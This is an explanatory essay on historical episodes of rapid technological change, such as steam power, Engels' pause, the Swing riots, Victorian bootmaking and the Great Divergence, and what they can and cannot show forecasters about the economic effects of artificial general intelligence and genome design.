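# Historical precedents for rapid technological change, and what they can and cannot tell us about artificial general intelligence and synthetic biology

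## What counts as a technological upheaval, and what is being extrapolated from it?

Historical precedents for rapid technological change are past episodes in which a new technology, or a cluster of them, changed how people produced goods, fought or lived within a few generations. They usually include the Industrial Revolution, electricity, computing, nuclear weapons and earlier biotechnology. Forecasters use these episodes to try to predict how artificial general intelligence and genome design will affect economies, workers and relations between states.

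Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, though published definitions differ. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks humans can, and adds that some definitions require only many of them. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, requires all the cognitive capacities of the human brain, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026). The difference between "all" and "many" matters for forecasting because if an AI can do only most of a job, a person must still do the rest.

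Synthetic biology is the engineering of organisms or biological parts to a design. One branch, genome design, involves writing or rewriting an organism's complete DNA, its genome, whereas older genetic engineering mostly changed one gene or a handful. Some genome designers now use AI models trained on DNA sequences.

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, with steam power as its characteristic technology. Its end date is a matter of convention. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) reproduce a scheme that divides the first industrial revolution into two bursts of change, one from 1770 to 1800, when coal displaced water power, and another from 1825 to 1850, when steam reached textiles and railways. That gives a working range of about 1770 to 1850. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025)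 counts a second revolution from the late nineteenth century, based on electricity, and a third from the late twentieth, based on information and communications technology.

The late twentieth-century episode is also called the Information Revolution. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date its start to 1971, the year Intel released its 4004 microprocessor, and date electrification in the United States from 1894 to 1930. The scheme that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use starts the computer age in 1983. That twelve-year difference is large when measuring an adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country or industry, because a later starting date makes the lag look shorter.

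### How economists measure the change

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get more machinery, and it also rises when they use the same machinery better. To separate these, economists calculate total factor productivity, the output growth that is left after counting the growth of labour, capital and other measured inputs. In the simplest version, with α standing for capital's share of income:

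growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour

In a hypothetical economy where output and capital both grow by 3 per cent a year, hours worked grow by 1 per cent, and capital earns a third of income, labour productivity grows by about 2 per cent. Subtracting the contributions of capital (1 point) and hours (0.67 points) from output growth leaves total factor productivity growth of about 1.3 per cent. The other 0.7 points of labour productivity growth come from extra capital per hour. Because total factor productivity growth is a remainder, it includes every error in measuring the inputs. The Council of Economic Advisers also warns against using it as an early sign of AI's effects, since firms must adopt a technology and adapt to it before the gains appear.

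Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. For small g, the denominator is close to g, and ln 2 is about 0.69, so the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. An economy growing at 2 per cent doubles in 35 years and one growing at 7 per cent in ten. Some forecasters expect AGI to bring explosive growth, which means world output growing about ten times faster than today, at roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. Under the rule, output would double in 3.5 years at the lower rate and 2.3 at the higher. The exact formula gives 3.8 and 2.6 years, because the approximation becomes less accurate as growth rates rise. It is too inaccurate to use for a quantity that doubles every four months, and so grows eightfold in a year.

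Readers of AI forecasts can easily confuse a change in the level of output with a change in its growth rate. The Council collected estimates of how much AI would raise the level of GDP, most of them over about ten years, that range from around 1 to 45 per cent. A 45 per cent increase over a decade amounts to about 3.8 percentage points of additional growth a year. The same column of the Council's table includes a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson for an AI able to do every human task. His figure is also 45 per cent, but it is a yearly growth rate, according to a note under the table. After ten years at that rate, an economy would be about 41 times its original size.

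The Council's comparison with railways needs similar care. The Council estimates that AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and likens this to the scale of the railway boom. But the railway figures it could find are shares of GDP (0.2 per cent in 1830 and 2.6 per cent at the peak in 1854), which are not directly comparable with an addition to GDP. The two booms may well be of similar size, but these figures cannot establish whether they are.

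### General purpose technologies and revolutionary technologies

A general purpose technology is one used across most of the economy that keeps improving and prompts further inventions, such as steam power, electricity or the computer. The definition comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) shows why the category matters to economists by comparing the electric dynamo with the light bulb, which is not a general purpose technology. Better lighting made nearly all work safer and easier, and productivity grew faster while the bulb was spreading. Once every workplace had bulbs, output per hour kept the gain, but its growth fell back to the old rate. The dynamo had a larger effect because it allowed firms to redesign their factories and led to new products, each with its own burst of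 growth. The paper adds a separate category for inventions that make research itself more productive, such as the compound microscope. It judges that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, has the characteristics of both categories.

Some scholars doubt that AI fits the category at all. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that testing for pervasiveness requires measuring it, which is hard for AI because engineers can embed it in almost any other technology. This objection bears more on how to classify AI than on its consequences. If AI is hard to measure because it is so widespread, that difficulty is not evidence that it lacks breadth.

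Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, draws a distinction that is more useful for forecasting, between general purpose technologies and revolutionary ones. General purpose technologies typically bring broad economic, military and political change, but in a gradual and staggered way, because many frictions slow it. A revolutionary technology changes the conditions of human life as farming and industry did. Garfinkel holds that AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology, and that it could also become revolutionary if it ultimately supplants human labour in most domains. The closest analogues would then be the Neolithic Revolution, in which people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution, rather than the smaller change brought by electricity.

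The categories overlap, which makes cases hard to count. Baily and colleagues give sixteen examples of general purpose technologies, including the domestication of plants and the steam engine. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology ever produced change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Clusters of technologies, together with other social factors, seem to have done so. They add that AI may itself be a cluster, since one underlying method has yielded language processing, machine vision and robotic learning. The economist Carlota Perez uses nearly the same words for a different distinction, so a technology that is "revolutionary" in her sense need not be in Garfinkel's. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she calls AI a revolutionary technology within a larger technological revolution that began with the microprocessor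 in the 1970s.

"Transformative AI", a common phrase in AI policy, has the same problem. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found that some writers use it for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition requires a transition comparable to, or greater than, those two revolutions. Another definition, from 2019, requires AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Two people can therefore agree that transformative AI will arrive by a given year while expecting changes as different in scale as electricity and the industrial revolution.

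They address this by grading transformative change by its breadth and extremity, and they treat all of it as practically irreversible. Narrowly transformative AI would alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war. Transformative AI would affect most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also have to shift basic measures of human progress. They plot four such measures from 1700 to 2000: war-making capacity, GDP per person, extreme poverty and the share of people living in democracies. No later wave of technology moved all four as the Industrial Revolution did. They wrote the scheme for AI, but it can also be applied to genome design, which might irreversibly transform medicine or biological warfare while leaving most of the economy much as it was.

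### Who argues from these precedents

Hassabis, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, have each used the past two centuries of technological change to support a policy on AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business (June 2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that AGI could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution… 10 times faster". A month later, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US standards body for advanced models, to which, Semafor reported, developers would submit new models 30 days before launch. In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI would cause a second Great Divergence, the first being the widening income gap that industrialisation opened between some countries and the rest. It used the question to support deregulation and American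 dominance in AI. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) is more sceptical. It notes that two centuries of great technological advances did not bring widespread job losses or social instability, and it rejects both the claim that AI is unique and the case for stringent regulation that others have built on that claim.

### Three ways of arguing from the past

The simplest argument extends a measured trend into the future. An AI forecaster may cite the Council's observation that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption double every few months, and extrapolate to a value for 2030. A forecaster of genome design may do the same with the length of the longest genome built in a laboratory, or with the price of making DNA. This works only if whatever drove the trend continues, and sometimes arithmetic alone rules that out. If spending on a technology starts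 at 1 per cent of GDP and that share doubles every year, it exceeds GDP in under seven years. Measures of performance have no such obvious ceiling, but improving them still takes money.

Taking a base rate, by contrast, uses evidence from other technologies. The forecaster takes the rate from a set of past cases, called a reference class, and assumes that the new case will resemble them. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. A forecaster who places AI in that class will therefore expect a wait. For genome design, a forecaster might count the years from the invention of each earlier genetic engineering technique to its first widely sold product, and expect something near the middle of the range.

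Most of the dispute is then about which class AI belongs to. General purpose technologies offer a fair number of cases and a record of gradual change, whereas Garfinkel's revolutionary technologies offer only two cases, thousands of years apart, which are too few to calculate a meaningful frequency. A larger class doesn't help if its members have little in common. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists seven great disruptions, among them writing, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the internet. It concludes that history offers no true singularity, a break after which familiar laws and trends stop applying, because institutions eventually absorbed each shock. Cases as different as a plague and the invention of writing are a weak basis for predicting how software will behave. The list also includes the exchange of crops, people and diseases between Europe and the Americas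 after 1492, a shock that European institutions absorbed better than Indigenous American ones did.

In the third procedure, the forecaster transfers a mechanism by identifying a cause and its effect in a known past case, the source, and arguing that the same cause is at work in the unknown case, the target. For example, factory owners had to rearrange production before they benefited from electricity, and firms may likewise have to reorganise office work before they benefit from AI. Similarly, computer engineers could build complicated machines from standard components that behaved predictably in combination, and anyone who expects genome design to develop as computing did is assuming that biological parts will also combine predictably.

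Mechanisms can carry over between cases that differ in most other ways. The economic historian Paul David (1989) compared the computer to the dynamo to explain why measured productivity had gained so little from computers, while granting that the analogy has many limitations if taken literally. His argument required only that both technologies spread widely, improved incrementally and depended on complementary technologies. A critic can check these features one at a time, which is harder to do with a bare claim that AI is "like" electricity. Some of them may be weaker for AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI could spread much faster than electricity did because it plugs into existing information technology. Firms may still have to change how their employees work, however.

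## How fast was the Industrial Revolution, and when did workers gain?

Growth during Britain's Industrial Revolution was slow by later standards. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) puts output growth at 0.6 per cent a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7 per cent from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4 per cent from 1831 to 1873. An economy growing at 1.7 per cent a year takes about 41 years to double. Of the 1.7 percentage points of annual growth between 1780 and 1831, extra workers contributed 0.8, extra capital 0.6 and total factor productivity only 0.3.

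### Steam power before and after 1830

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Some sixty years later, Britain's steam engines supplied about 160,000 horsepower, no more than water power did, and made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital stock. Crafts attributes the delay to cost. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so mill owners who could use water had little reason to switch. Higher pressure saved fuel but required better boilers, and high-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. A steam horsepower cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870.

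Crafts estimates what steam added to labour productivity by summing two effects. The first is the growth of steam capital per worker, weighted by steam capital's share of national income. The second is the saving from cheaper power, which is the fall in the cost of a horsepower multiplied by the number of horsepower in use. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the cost fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, and Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower at the end of the period. The saving was therefore about £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP, which added about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth over the forty years. For 1760 to 1800 the saving was only 0.2 per cent of GDP because Britain had just 35,000 steam horsepower, even though Watt's engine had made power much cheaper.

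With railways included, steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. It added 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850, mostly through railways, and its contribution peaked at 0.38 points from 1850 to 1870. These figures leave out indirect effects, such as firms' gains from clustering together. Crafts argues that counting these effects would strengthen his conclusion that steam's main contribution came late, because they were probably larger after 1850. He adds that inventors had developed the major textile machines for other power sources. Spinning machines could therefore take over a trade decades before steam did much for national productivity.

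### When productivity began to grow

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870 and date its first sustained growth to about 1600. They have no direct measure of output for most of those centuries, so they infer productivity from wages and population. Their main wage series covers unskilled building workers. For population, they use a standard reconstruction from 1540 onwards and village and manor records before that.

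The reasoning starts from the fact that land was fixed. When the population grew, more people worked the same land, each additional worker produced less, and wages fell. In the simplest version of the model:

log of real wage = constant + log of productivity − b × log of workforce

The Black Death can be used to estimate b because it killed so many people that other influences on wages between the 1340s and the 1360s were probably small by comparison. The estimate is 0.7, which means that a 10 per cent larger workforce lowers wages by about 6.5 per cent if productivity does not change. Any change in wages that the size of the workforce cannot explain is then treated as a change in productivity. By 1630, after three centuries of plague and recovery, England had returned to almost the same combination of population and wages as in 1300, which implies no lasting gain in productivity. Over the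 following decades population and wages rose together, which could not have happened without a lasting gain in productivity.

The date of the change is less certain than the growth itself. In the simple model, the probability that the change came before 1680 is 73 per cent. If it did, growth began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some historians credit with starting it by securing property rights.

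Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth rose from 2 per cent per decade before 1800 to 5 per cent per decade, or about half a per cent a year, between 1810 and 1860, with a likely range of 3 to 8 per cent per decade. This estimate allows land to matter less and less to production after 1760. If they hold the importance of land constant, the estimate rises to 16 per cent per decade. Rents rose only modestly while the workforce and the capital stock grew rapidly, which suggests that land was ceasing to limit production. The main reason was coal, which replaced energy from firewood and from animals that had to be fed. Annual energy use in England and Wales rose from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850, and nearly all of the increase came from coal.

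The estimates of 5 and 16 per cent differ mostly in how they define productivity. Under either one, England escaped a limit that had held for centuries, but the lower estimate counts that escape separately from productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the escape mainly to steam engines. But coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700 and nearly four-fifths in 1800, when steam engines were still few. Much of the coal must have gone to heating, which would explain how it could relieve the pressure on land while steam power added so little to productivity.

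### The dispute over Engels' pause

Historians disagree more sharply about who received the gains. Engels' pause, named after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, is the period of early British industrialisation when output per worker rose much faster than real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) calculates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, real wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent.

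Across the full 120 years, output per worker multiplied by about 2.8 and real wages by about 2.5. Workers as a class did eventually share in the growth, but few people who started work in 1780 could have lived to see it. Allen's growth rates for shorter periods show when the gap opened:

| Period | Growth in output per worker (% a year) | Growth in real wages (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
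| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen's explanation is that new technology raised the demand for capital. The profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth, and capital's share of national income doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. Owners saved and invested part of these profits. Once they had built up the capital the new methods required, wages began to rise in line with productivity. In this account, inequality was integral to industrialisation because profits paid for the investment.

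The wage figures come from the economic historian Charles Feinstein, who divided manual workers' average earnings by a cost-of-living index. Gregory Clark, also an economic historian, finds faster growth in wages and slower growth in output, and concludes that workers gained more than capitalists did. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. The choice of wage series also affects profits, because Allen calculates them by subtracting wages and rent from GDP. If Feinstein's figures understate wages, Allen's profit estimates are too high. As a partial check, business records imply returns of 9 to 13 per cent in the cotton industry around 1800, and of 12 to 16 per cent in woollen and worsted firms in the 1850s. Allen argues that the later figure is consistent with returns of over 20 per cent on fixed capital, since about half of business capital was trade credit. But the records cover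 different industries, so they cannot show that profit rates doubled across the economy.

Another explanation, from Bouscasse and colleagues, is that the population grew so quickly that it held wages down even as productivity rose. Allen also concludes that wages would not have stagnated without population growth, but he gives slow capital accumulation a role as well. The two accounts also cover different years. Bouscasse and colleagues mainly use Clark's wages for builders, which fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 and then rose sharply. The wage stagnation they describe was therefore largely over by 1800, just when the stagnation Allen describes began.

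Their model is also poorly suited to testing whether employers took a growing share. It assumes that employers paid workers the value of what an additional worker produced. If pay had fallen increasingly below that value, the gap would have appeared in the model as slower productivity growth. Taken at face value, the model's formula also implies that labour earned only 23 per cent of income in 1760, whereas Allen puts labour's share at about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that income shares can differ from the numbers in their formula if land and labour are poor substitutes for each other, but the model is still better evidence on population and wages than on the division of income.

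Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because workers bought different goods from the ones they made. If a cotton worker's pay keeps up with the value of the cloth she makes, but bread becomes more expensive relative to cloth, she can afford less even though her employer takes no larger share of the proceeds. Crafts finds that wages measured against the prices of what workers produced grew at about the same rate as their productivity.

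Allen's own figures are partly consistent with this. Labour's share falls from about 60 to 50 per cent when he measures it in constant prices, but only from 50 to 45 per cent between 1801 and 1841 in the prices of the time. He takes the second result as proof that changes in relative prices cannot explain the whole fall, but it also suggests that they explain a good part of it.

The size of the pause also depends on the dates chosen. ITIF (2020), summarising Crafts's research, reports that wages rose by 12 per cent and GDP per worker by 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820. On those figures there was hardly a pause, but they leave out much of the period in dispute. Allen's comparison runs to 1840, and in his table output per worker was growing at over 1 per cent a year during the 1830s.

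In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome given how fast the population was rising. In his work on AI, he adds that the first Industrial Revolution is not a template for a general purpose technology that does major harm to living standards. He argues that the Revolution's essential contribution was a new method of invention that sped up technological progress in the long run. His evidence is strong against the claim that early industrialisation combined rapid productivity growth with a collapse in labour's share, but it does not show what would happen if productivity did grow rapidly.

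In ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, Robert Atkinson argues that Britain was paying off enormous debts from the Napoleonic Wars, that repeated bad harvests lowered living standards, and that productivity grew too slowly to give either workers or owners much. The debts and harvests might explain why wages lagged, which weakens the case for blaming technology, but they don't show that there was no pause in wage growth. Allen considers similar explanations, including the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. He suspects that they were incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them, but a model can fit the past while leaving out a cause that mattered.

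Atkinson's best point is that labour productivity grew slowly, by less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830, so even an equal division of the gains would have raised wages only gradually. He also cites a finding that labour's share changed little between 1820 and 1870. This is weaker evidence against Allen. In Allen's account, the share fell until about the middle of the century and then recovered, and a comparison of 1820 with 1870 could easily miss that pattern.

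### Spinners, weavers and town dwellers

National averages show little about what happened to people whose trades disappeared. Before the Industrial Revolution, women and children spun wool, cotton and flax into yarn at home. Schneider estimates in *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* that spinning employed up to 20 per cent of women and children by about 1770. In an article for *Past & Present*, he puts the total at about 700,000 workers, or 8 per cent of Britain's population. Spinning machines invented in the 1760s and 1770s took over the work. The growing factory districts did not offer enough jobs to replace those that hand spinners had lost, and widespread unemployment and underemployment lasted into at least the 1830s. Schneider calls this the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined.

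The same machines at first helped handloom weavers. Cheap yarn increased the demand for people to weave it, and the trade expanded quickly. But weaving plain cloth was easy to learn, and the influx of newcomers put downward pressure on earnings even before power looms were common. The trade collapsed as power looms spread from the 1820s onwards. In 1800 the weavers would have seemed to be among the winners from mechanisation. A generation later they were still competing with machines, and many had few other skills to sell.

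Children often went from spinning at home to working in a mill. Their earnings helped their families, but a wage index doesn't account for long hours or lost schooling. In 1833, Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine.

Wage figures also leave out the harm to health from moving to a town. Death rates were well above the countryside's in the large industrial towns, so part of the higher urban wage compensated workers for a shorter life. Records of army recruits suggest that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born somewhat earlier, which would point to worse childhood nutrition or more disease. This evidence is less secure because recruits were volunteers, and the kind of man who enlisted changed with the availability of other work. Atkinson, however, quotes an *Economic History Review* article that finds large material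 gains after 1820, even when well-being includes health and the environment. Such gains would still have come too late for most of the hand spinners.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Farm labourers also lost work to machines, and in their case economists have been able to test the connection with unrest. Threshing grain by hand, to separate it from its husks, provided up to half of labourers' winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but farmers bought few until prices fell and reliability improved after 1810. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began the "Captain Swing" riots, which spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830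 alone. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. They located threshing machines using farming surveys from the period and newspaper advertisements, most of which were for farms that came with a machine. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one.

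This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, and parishes with machines may have been unusual in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected where farmers bought machines but should have had no separate influence on riots. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils because heavy clay held too much water. Parishes with heavy soil had about half as many machines as those with light soil, and markedly fewer riots. Before 1830, soil had made no difference to unrest, and it was also unrelated to spending on poor relief. These checks make the method credible, though they cannot rule out some other grievance specific to wheat districts in 1830.

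The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Using soil in this way, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional machine on record led to about 6.4 more riots. For the roughly 600 machines in their data, that would mean about 3,800 riots, more than actually took place. The margin of error is wide enough to allow for a smaller total. The records also miss most machines, so each one on record probably represents several. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised any.

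The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half. Displaced labourers near a town could more easily leave for other work. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed much of the common land, on which labourers had once kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive, because they could not apply the soil method to the smaller groups.

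### Bootmakers after the sewing machine

The mechanisation of English bootmaking went more gently. In 1851 about 220,000 people made boots in England, roughly one worker in thirty, most of them by hand. Manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather in the late 1850s, and according to Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, workers with the new technology could produce more than four times as much as those without it. In at least one district, thousands of bootmakers went on strike for over a year to stop mechanisation.

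The newsletter's account draws on a paper by the economic historian Hillary Vipond, who used over 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911 to follow tasks within bootmaking. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs emerged. Cheaper boots sold in larger numbers, and factories hired machinists, riveters, clerks and foremen. The industry still employed about 213,000 people in 1911, but England's population had roughly doubled over the period, so bootmaking provided a much smaller share of the country's jobs than before.

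Vipond finds that the machines rarely displaced established bootmakers, who had spent years learning the trade. The craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. The next generation had to look for other work, often in another place. Craft bootmakers had worked all over England, but nearly half of the new jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire.

Women may have fared worse. In preliminary results on the Economic History Society's *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* page, Vipond estimated that about 30,000 female bootmakers experienced technological unemployment and 110,000 men experienced displacement. Binders, who sewed the upper parts of boots by hand, saw some of the steepest declines, and the sewing machine took over exactly that task. The later abstract is more reassuring about established workers, but its explanation for the decline concerns young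 men and does not settle what happened to the binders.

The bootmakers had two advantages over the threshers. People bought many more boots once they were cheaper, whereas the size of the harvest limited how much grain there was to thresh. The factories also created skilled and clerical jobs, while farmers replaced threshers with horses, women and boys. Vipond told Platypus Economics that the pace of change also mattered, because it was slow enough for older workers to finish their careers in the trade. If AI spreads much faster, new jobs may have to appear within a few years to give existing workers the same protection.

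## Why did some countries gain generations before others?

The Industrial Revolution also divided countries, and this division, called the Great Divergence, lasted much longer than Engels' pause did within Britain. Economic historians measure it by comparing GDP per person, adjusted for inflation and differences in living costs. The table gives the economist Angus Maddison's estimates in 1990 international dollars, with each Asian country's income as a percentage of Britain's in brackets. India includes present-day Pakistan and Bangladesh in 1820 and 1913, but not in 2008.

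| Country | 1820 | 1913 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,706 | 4,921 | 23,742 |
| China | 600 (35%) | 552 (11%) | 6,725 (28%) |
| India | 533 (31%) | 673 (14%) | 2,975 (13%) |

The gap widened before 1913 almost entirely because Britain grew. British income per person almost tripled, while Chinese income fell by 8 per cent and Indian income rose by about a quarter. Relative to Britain, India was slightly poorer in 2008 than in 1913, although its average income had more than quadrupled. The Maddison Project, a group of scholars who continue Maddison's work, has since revised his estimates and now gives them in 2011 prices. In its 2020 edition, average income in 2018 was $38,058 in Britain, $13,102 in China (34 per cent of the British level) and $6,806 in India (18 per cent).

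The early figures are much less reliable than the late ones. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* repeats the Maddison Project's warning that no official statistics fully covered GDP before 1900. Researchers estimate much of pre-industrial output indirectly, from wages and the share of people living in towns. Maddison's figure for China is exactly 600 dollars in 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, which suggests that he assumed stagnation rather than measuring each year separately. Other historians think he badly underestimated Asian incomes. Andre Gunder Frank and Robert Denemark argued that his figures for Asia up to 1820 might be wrong by a factor of two. Paul Bairoch estimated that in 1800 the average Chinese income was still slightly above Western Europe's.

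This disagreement affects how much of the gap we can credit to new technology. In Bairoch's estimates, today's rich countries were only about 5 per cent ahead of today's poor ones in 1800 but had more than three times their income by 1913, so almost the whole gap opened during industrialisation. On Maddison's figures, Britain already had about three times the income of India or China in 1820, when steam had added very little to British productivity. If so, some of Britain's lead must have come from earlier growth, which fits Bouscasse and colleagues' finding that English productivity began to rise around 1600.

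### Energy, knowledge and government

Explanations of the divergence are useful to forecasters because they predict different winners. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, argue that the Industrial Revolution involved more than a growing mastery of energy, which is commonly said to have removed the main limit on production. They point to a whole engineering culture, with advances in physics and chemistry, and to new goods and medical progress such as smallpox vaccination. They also stress Parliament's ability to reorganise property rights when new investments required it. Investors had to trust Parliament not to abuse this power, which could easily have turned into arbitrary confiscation. They argue that governments develop this combination of flexibility and restraint only slowly, and that without it the Industrial Revolution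 could have failed.

If energy was decisive, countries with cheap power should gain first from a technology that uses a lot of it. If engineering knowledge mattered more, the gains should go to countries whose workers can adapt and repair the technology, and should spread as people learn. If government was the main constraint, a country could have both coal and engineers and still gain little. Britain had all three advantages, so we cannot tell from its history alone which was indispensable.

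Being first did not guarantee a lasting lead. The United States adopted the same technologies later than Britain but overtook it in income per person, while Britain's lead over India and China was still growing. The Maddison Project now estimates that the United States drew level in about 1880, though Maddison's original estimates had it overtaking Britain in the early twentieth century. A comparison for 1907–09 puts American income per person 26 per cent above Britain's.

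### Late arrival and light use

Adoption lags only partly explain how incomes could diverge even though technologies eventually arrived everywhere. Countries can also differ in how much they use a technology once it has arrived, which is known as an intensity gap. The distinction between lags and intensity gaps comes from work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. In *The Next Great Divergence*, Schellekens (2025), the chief economist for Asia-Pacific at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), uses it to argue that incomes diverged because poorer countries got the technologies but used them less.

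Suppose that countries A and B both get electricity in the same year, and that workers with electric machinery produce 50 per cent more than workers without it. With output per worker starting at 100, and s standing for the share of workers who have the machinery:

output per worker = 100 × (1 + 0.5 × s)

After thirty years, 80 per cent of workers in A have electric machinery, but only 20 per cent in B. Output per worker is 140 in A and 110 in B, so A is 27 per cent more productive even though both countries have the same adoption lag.

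Suppose that country C gets electricity ten years later but equips its workers as quickly as A did. If each country equips a constant share of its workers every year, C overtakes B less than four years after its first connection. By year thirty, 53 per cent of C's workers have electric machinery and its output per worker is about 127. C can also catch up with A once A has no more workers to equip, whereas B will stay behind until it speeds up. A ranking based only on when electricity arrived would put B above C.

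The internet is now creating a similar gap. Schellekens reports that access has expanded rapidly across Asia and the Pacific, although large differences between countries remain. But according to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, only one in four of the region's urban residents and fewer than one in five of its rural residents can use basic spreadsheet functions. Many people with a connection therefore cannot use it for ordinary office work. Spreadsheet skills are only a rough measure of how intensively people use the internet, since a farmer may benefit from weather forecasts and mobile payments without using a spreadsheet.

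A country can also lose from a technology it hardly uses, because its producers have to compete with those who do use it. The spinning machines that displaced British hand spinners also lowered the price of yarn, and cheap exports could displace hand spinners abroad too. India's national income is a poor test of whether this happened there. In Maddison's estimates, Indian income per person is exactly the same in 1870 as in 1820, which probably reflects missing data more than real stability. Even an accurate average could conceal the loss of an industry if its workers moved into farming.

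India's total output rose by more than 80 per cent between 1820 and 1913, but its share of world output fell from 16 per cent to 7.5 per cent because other economies grew faster. Its share would have fallen even if Indian manufacturing had not lost a single job, so we cannot tell from the fall how much damage foreign machinery did. Measuring that damage would require figures on employment or production in particular trades.

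### From the Great Divergence to AI

The Council of Economic Advisers compares countries' AI investment, performance and use to consider whether AI could cause a second divergence. It excludes AGI because an AI able to do every human task would make for a very different world, so its evidence concerns AI that still needs people to work alongside it.

The United States has a large lead in AI investment. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, which ranked second. These figures exaggerate the gap in effort because the Chinese government also spent heavily. The Council cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI for 2025.

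The Council also reports that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. That figure comes from a dataset covering only 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity, so the recorded American machines make up between 7 and 15 per cent of the world total. The 74 per cent is accurate only if the unrecorded machines are distributed among countries in much the same way, and a country whose operators disclose less would appear to have less capacity than it does. The United States probably does lead, but the size of its lead is quite uncertain.

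Use of AI is spread more widely than investment in it. Middle-income economies accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, more than their share of the world economy, and only 19 per cent of ChatGPT traffic came from the United States. Low-income economies accounted for less than 1 per cent of use. The Council attributes the gap to differences in electricity, data centres, internet access, language and digital skills.

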